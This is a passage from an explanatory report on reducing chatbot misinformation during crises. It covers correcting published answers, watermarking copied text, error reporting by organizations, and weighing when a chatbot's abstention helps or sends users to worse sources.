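Organizations could help by publishing notices that software can recognize. In 2020 Google let schools, hospitals and governments mark their COVID-19 announcements with a standard label in the page's code, so that its search engine could display them. In June 2025 it announced it would retire this feature and its support for a similar label on fact-checks. A chatbot company could revive the idea cheaply, but it would have to keep forgers from using the label.

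### Correcting answers after they are out

Some false answers will get through every check, and what a developer can do next depends on where those answers appeared. Grok's public replies are the easiest to correct because the company has all of them and knows which accounts asked. When a Community Note appears or the facts become clear, it could search for replies on the same post that contradict them and add a correction to each. At most about 76 replies under the fake airport video affirmed the strike, and software could easily find that many. Since 2023, X has notified people who liked, reposted or replied to a post when a note later appears on it. It could do the same for people who tagged Grok and got a wrong answer.

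Correcting old replies does not prevent new errors, as Grok's repeated error about the Gaza photograph showed. Developers can add the correct fact to the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. After the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic added the winner's name to Claude's published system prompt because the model's training data ended too early. This works immediately and takes almost no work for one fact, but it would not work for the thousands of details people ask about in a war. Those would need a searchable list of known errors.

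A false claim is harder to correct when a model made it in a private answer. A company could write to everyone who had received the claim about the girls' school, but it would have to search private conversations to find them, which many users would dislike even for a good purpose. The message would also have to repeat the claim, though only to people who had already read it.

#### Keeping the chatbot's name on its text

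Once someone pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, the developer has no way to reach the report's readers. The simplest defense is to add a line giving the chatbot's name, the date and the question whenever a user copies text. Some news websites already attach a source line to copied passages. The analyst who wrote about the Chinese ship could still have deleted such a line, but would have had to do it deliberately instead of losing the source just by copying the text.

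A watermark is harder to remove. In a simple scheme, a secret key randomly divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model favors words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favored words. If ordinary text uses them 50% of the time and watermarked text 70%, a 200-word passage would contain about 140, and the chance of unmarked text reaching that number is less than one in ten million. A 20-word sentence would contain about 14, and unmarked text gets that many about 6% of the time. So the method works on a page of text but not on a single sentence, which is what people are most likely to copy. Rewriting or translation also weakens the watermark. Important details such as names and catalogue numbers can carry little of it because the model has little choice in how to write them.

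Google uses a more refined version called SynthID. In a 2024 Nature paper, its researchers reported a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, in which users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. Watermarking therefore seems to have little effect on quality. Coordination is a bigger problem, since a police force or newsroom checking a document would need every major developer's detector, and text from models that anyone can download may carry no watermark.

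#### Reports from organizations and data for fact-checkers

Chatbots usually have a button for reporting a bad answer, but it serves the person who asked. The council or shipping line that the answer misrepresents may never have seen the conversation, so it needs its own form, with a way to prove its identity and a person who replies. Google's search engine offers a partial precedent, since organizations can claim the information panel that Google shows about them and suggest changes. Developers could then turn each confirmed report into a test question for the next model, as OpenAI's flagged conversations suggest, so that they would notice if the error came back.

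Such a route can be abused. A ministry could use it to suppress an accurate report of a massacre, or a company to remove mention of an embarrassing lawsuit. When an organization disputes a claim, the chatbot should therefore say that the organization denies it, with a link, and the developer should wait for evidence before deleting the claim. Checking identities and evidence takes trained people, which makes this one of the more expensive measures and perhaps the one that companies are least eager to fund.

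Developers also know how many people have asked about a claim and what they were told. Organizations and fact-checkers badly need this information when deciding whether to issue a denial. A daily list of the most common doubtful claims in a crisis area, with rounded counts and samples of the chatbot's answers, would remove most of the guesswork. The list would have to leave out rare questions, because in a small town a question about one clinic can identify the person who asked.

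### Does "I don't know" send people somewhere worse?

Most of these measures make a chatbot say less, which could help rumors spread. According to rumor theory, people pass on rumors when an important question remains unanswered. If a chatbot declines to answer, a frightened resident may turn to a neighbor or an anonymous channel with no better information.

The rumor model described earlier lends this worry some support. With its invented rates, abstaining left the rumor's reach unchanged, while always answering increased it only if the chatbot was wrong nearly 60% of the time. A developer could conclude that a chatbot that guesses with mediocre accuracy does more good than one that admits it doesn't know. The experiment by Renault and colleagues, in which chatbots' fact-checks improved people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do, also supports the worry, since a chatbot that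 abstains misses the chance to correct a false belief.

But that experiment and that part of the model both assume that the chatbot can find a right answer. It usually can for a claim about an old photograph or a politician's record, and an overcautious chatbot that declined to answer would deprive users of a real benefit. The location of the patients is not yet available to find. If the town has five schools, a guess is wrong four times in five, well above the error rate at which guessing makes things worse.

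When neither answering nor abstaining is clearly better, the choice depends on what people do next. Suppose 100 residents ask a question that the chatbot would get wrong 40% of the time. If it answers, 40 people end up with a false belief. If it abstains, perhaps 60 of them ask elsewhere, where 30% of the answers are wrong, so 18 end up with a false belief and 42 with a true one. Abstaining more than halves the number of people misled but leaves 40 without an answer. If the chatbot would be wrong only 10% of the time, answering misleads fewer people and helps more. With these made-up figures, the same number of people are misled either way when the chatbot's error rate is 18%. If more than 30% of the answers elsewhere were wrong, as may happen in a town where an armed group runs the only active channel, a developer should let its chatbot answer somewhat more often.

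No study cited here has measured what share of people go elsewhere after a chatbot declines to answer, or what they find there. That is the main evidence needed to settle the argument. Developers are in a good position to collect it, since they can see whether users rephrase the question, follow the link or leave, and could randomly assign users to different wordings of an abstention. They would also need a survey to learn whether users turned to a neighbor or an anonymous channel.

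The wording probably matters as much as the decision to abstain. A bare refusal is much like "no comment," which tends to make people suspicious unless a standing policy explains it. A chatbot can explain itself by telling users that no hospital or ministry has published anything yet, what it searched, and when to ask again. In the example above, if half of the 60 people who look elsewhere went to the hospital's own page and found nothing false there, the number misled would fall from 18 to 9. The chatbot can also give advice that holds whatever the facts turn out to be, such as calling the emergency number before driving a patient anywhere.

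It also helps if a chatbot can withhold a doubtful detail without refusing to discuss the whole subject. If three news agencies with reporters there say that shells hit the hospital, the chatbot can confirm it and still decline to name a school. This is harder for a model than a blanket refusal, which may be why companies have preferred blanket refusals for elections.

Commercial pressure discourages these measures. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits declined fewer questions once they could search the web, and Mythos 5.1 abstains less than its predecessor. A user who gets "nobody has confirmed this" from one chatbot can get a school's name from another within seconds, and may well think the second one better. A company that abstains alone therefore risks losing users without protecting them. A shared rule for declared emergencies would reduce that risk, and governments or industry bodies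 could broker one. However, any rule that lets a government declare an emergency also lets it silence chatbots about its own conduct.

### What developers cannot fix alone

Platforms control how far a screenshot of an AI answer spreads and whether a correction appears with it. xAI and X are part of the same business, so xAI could fix both Grok's replies and how X displays them. OpenAI and Google have no say in how X or Telegram handles screenshots of their models' answers. They also can't control models that anyone can download, because a developer can't add a crisis setting or a correction to copies already on other people's computers.

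Links and labels, like any measure that depends on reading, help only users who take the time to open or read them. Employers can do more than developers about users' haste by requiring a named source for each factual claim in a report and having a second person check it. Both steps take up working hours in the weeks when a police force or military command has the fewest to spare.

Governments and armies control much of the information that chatbots lack during wars and crises. When officials haven't released it, the best a chatbot can do is say so. Officials sometimes have good reasons to stay silent, such as protecting an operation or waiting to tell families. But the longer they stay silent, the more people will ask, and the more often a model with any tendency to guess will do so.

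The table sets out the measures in the order in which a false detail would meet them.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize confident errors in training and tests | The model invents a detail | Strong for settled facts: Gemini 4's 4% hallucination rate at Artificial Analysis. Untested on breaking news | Some correct answers lost; users may prefer a bolder rival |
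| Admit that a search failed or found nothing | The model answers without sources | OpenAI reports a tenfold drop in failures between two models | Very small |
| Date sources and separate confirmed from reported | Retrieval brings back old or weak pages | Reasoning from past errors | Longer answers |
| Attribute statements only with a supporting link | The model puts words in an organization's mouth | Partial precedents, no trial in a crisis | Delay, computing, true statements struck out |
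| Detect surges and tighten the rules | Many people ask during an information gap | Google's search notices; election limits of 2024 | False alarms, missed events, disputes over who is official |
| Correct public replies and notify readers | A wrong reply spreads in a thread | X's notices for Community Notes; none for chatbot replies | Small on X; private chats would need searching |
| Keep the chatbot's name on copied text | Source loss | Watermarks work on long passages and fail on single sentences | Agreement among developers; users can remove a label |
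| Give organizations a way to report errors | The same error returns | Precedent in search panels; no results for chatbots | Trained staff, attempts at censorship |
| Share counts of doubtful claims | An organization decides whether to issue a denial | No trial | Privacy in small places |
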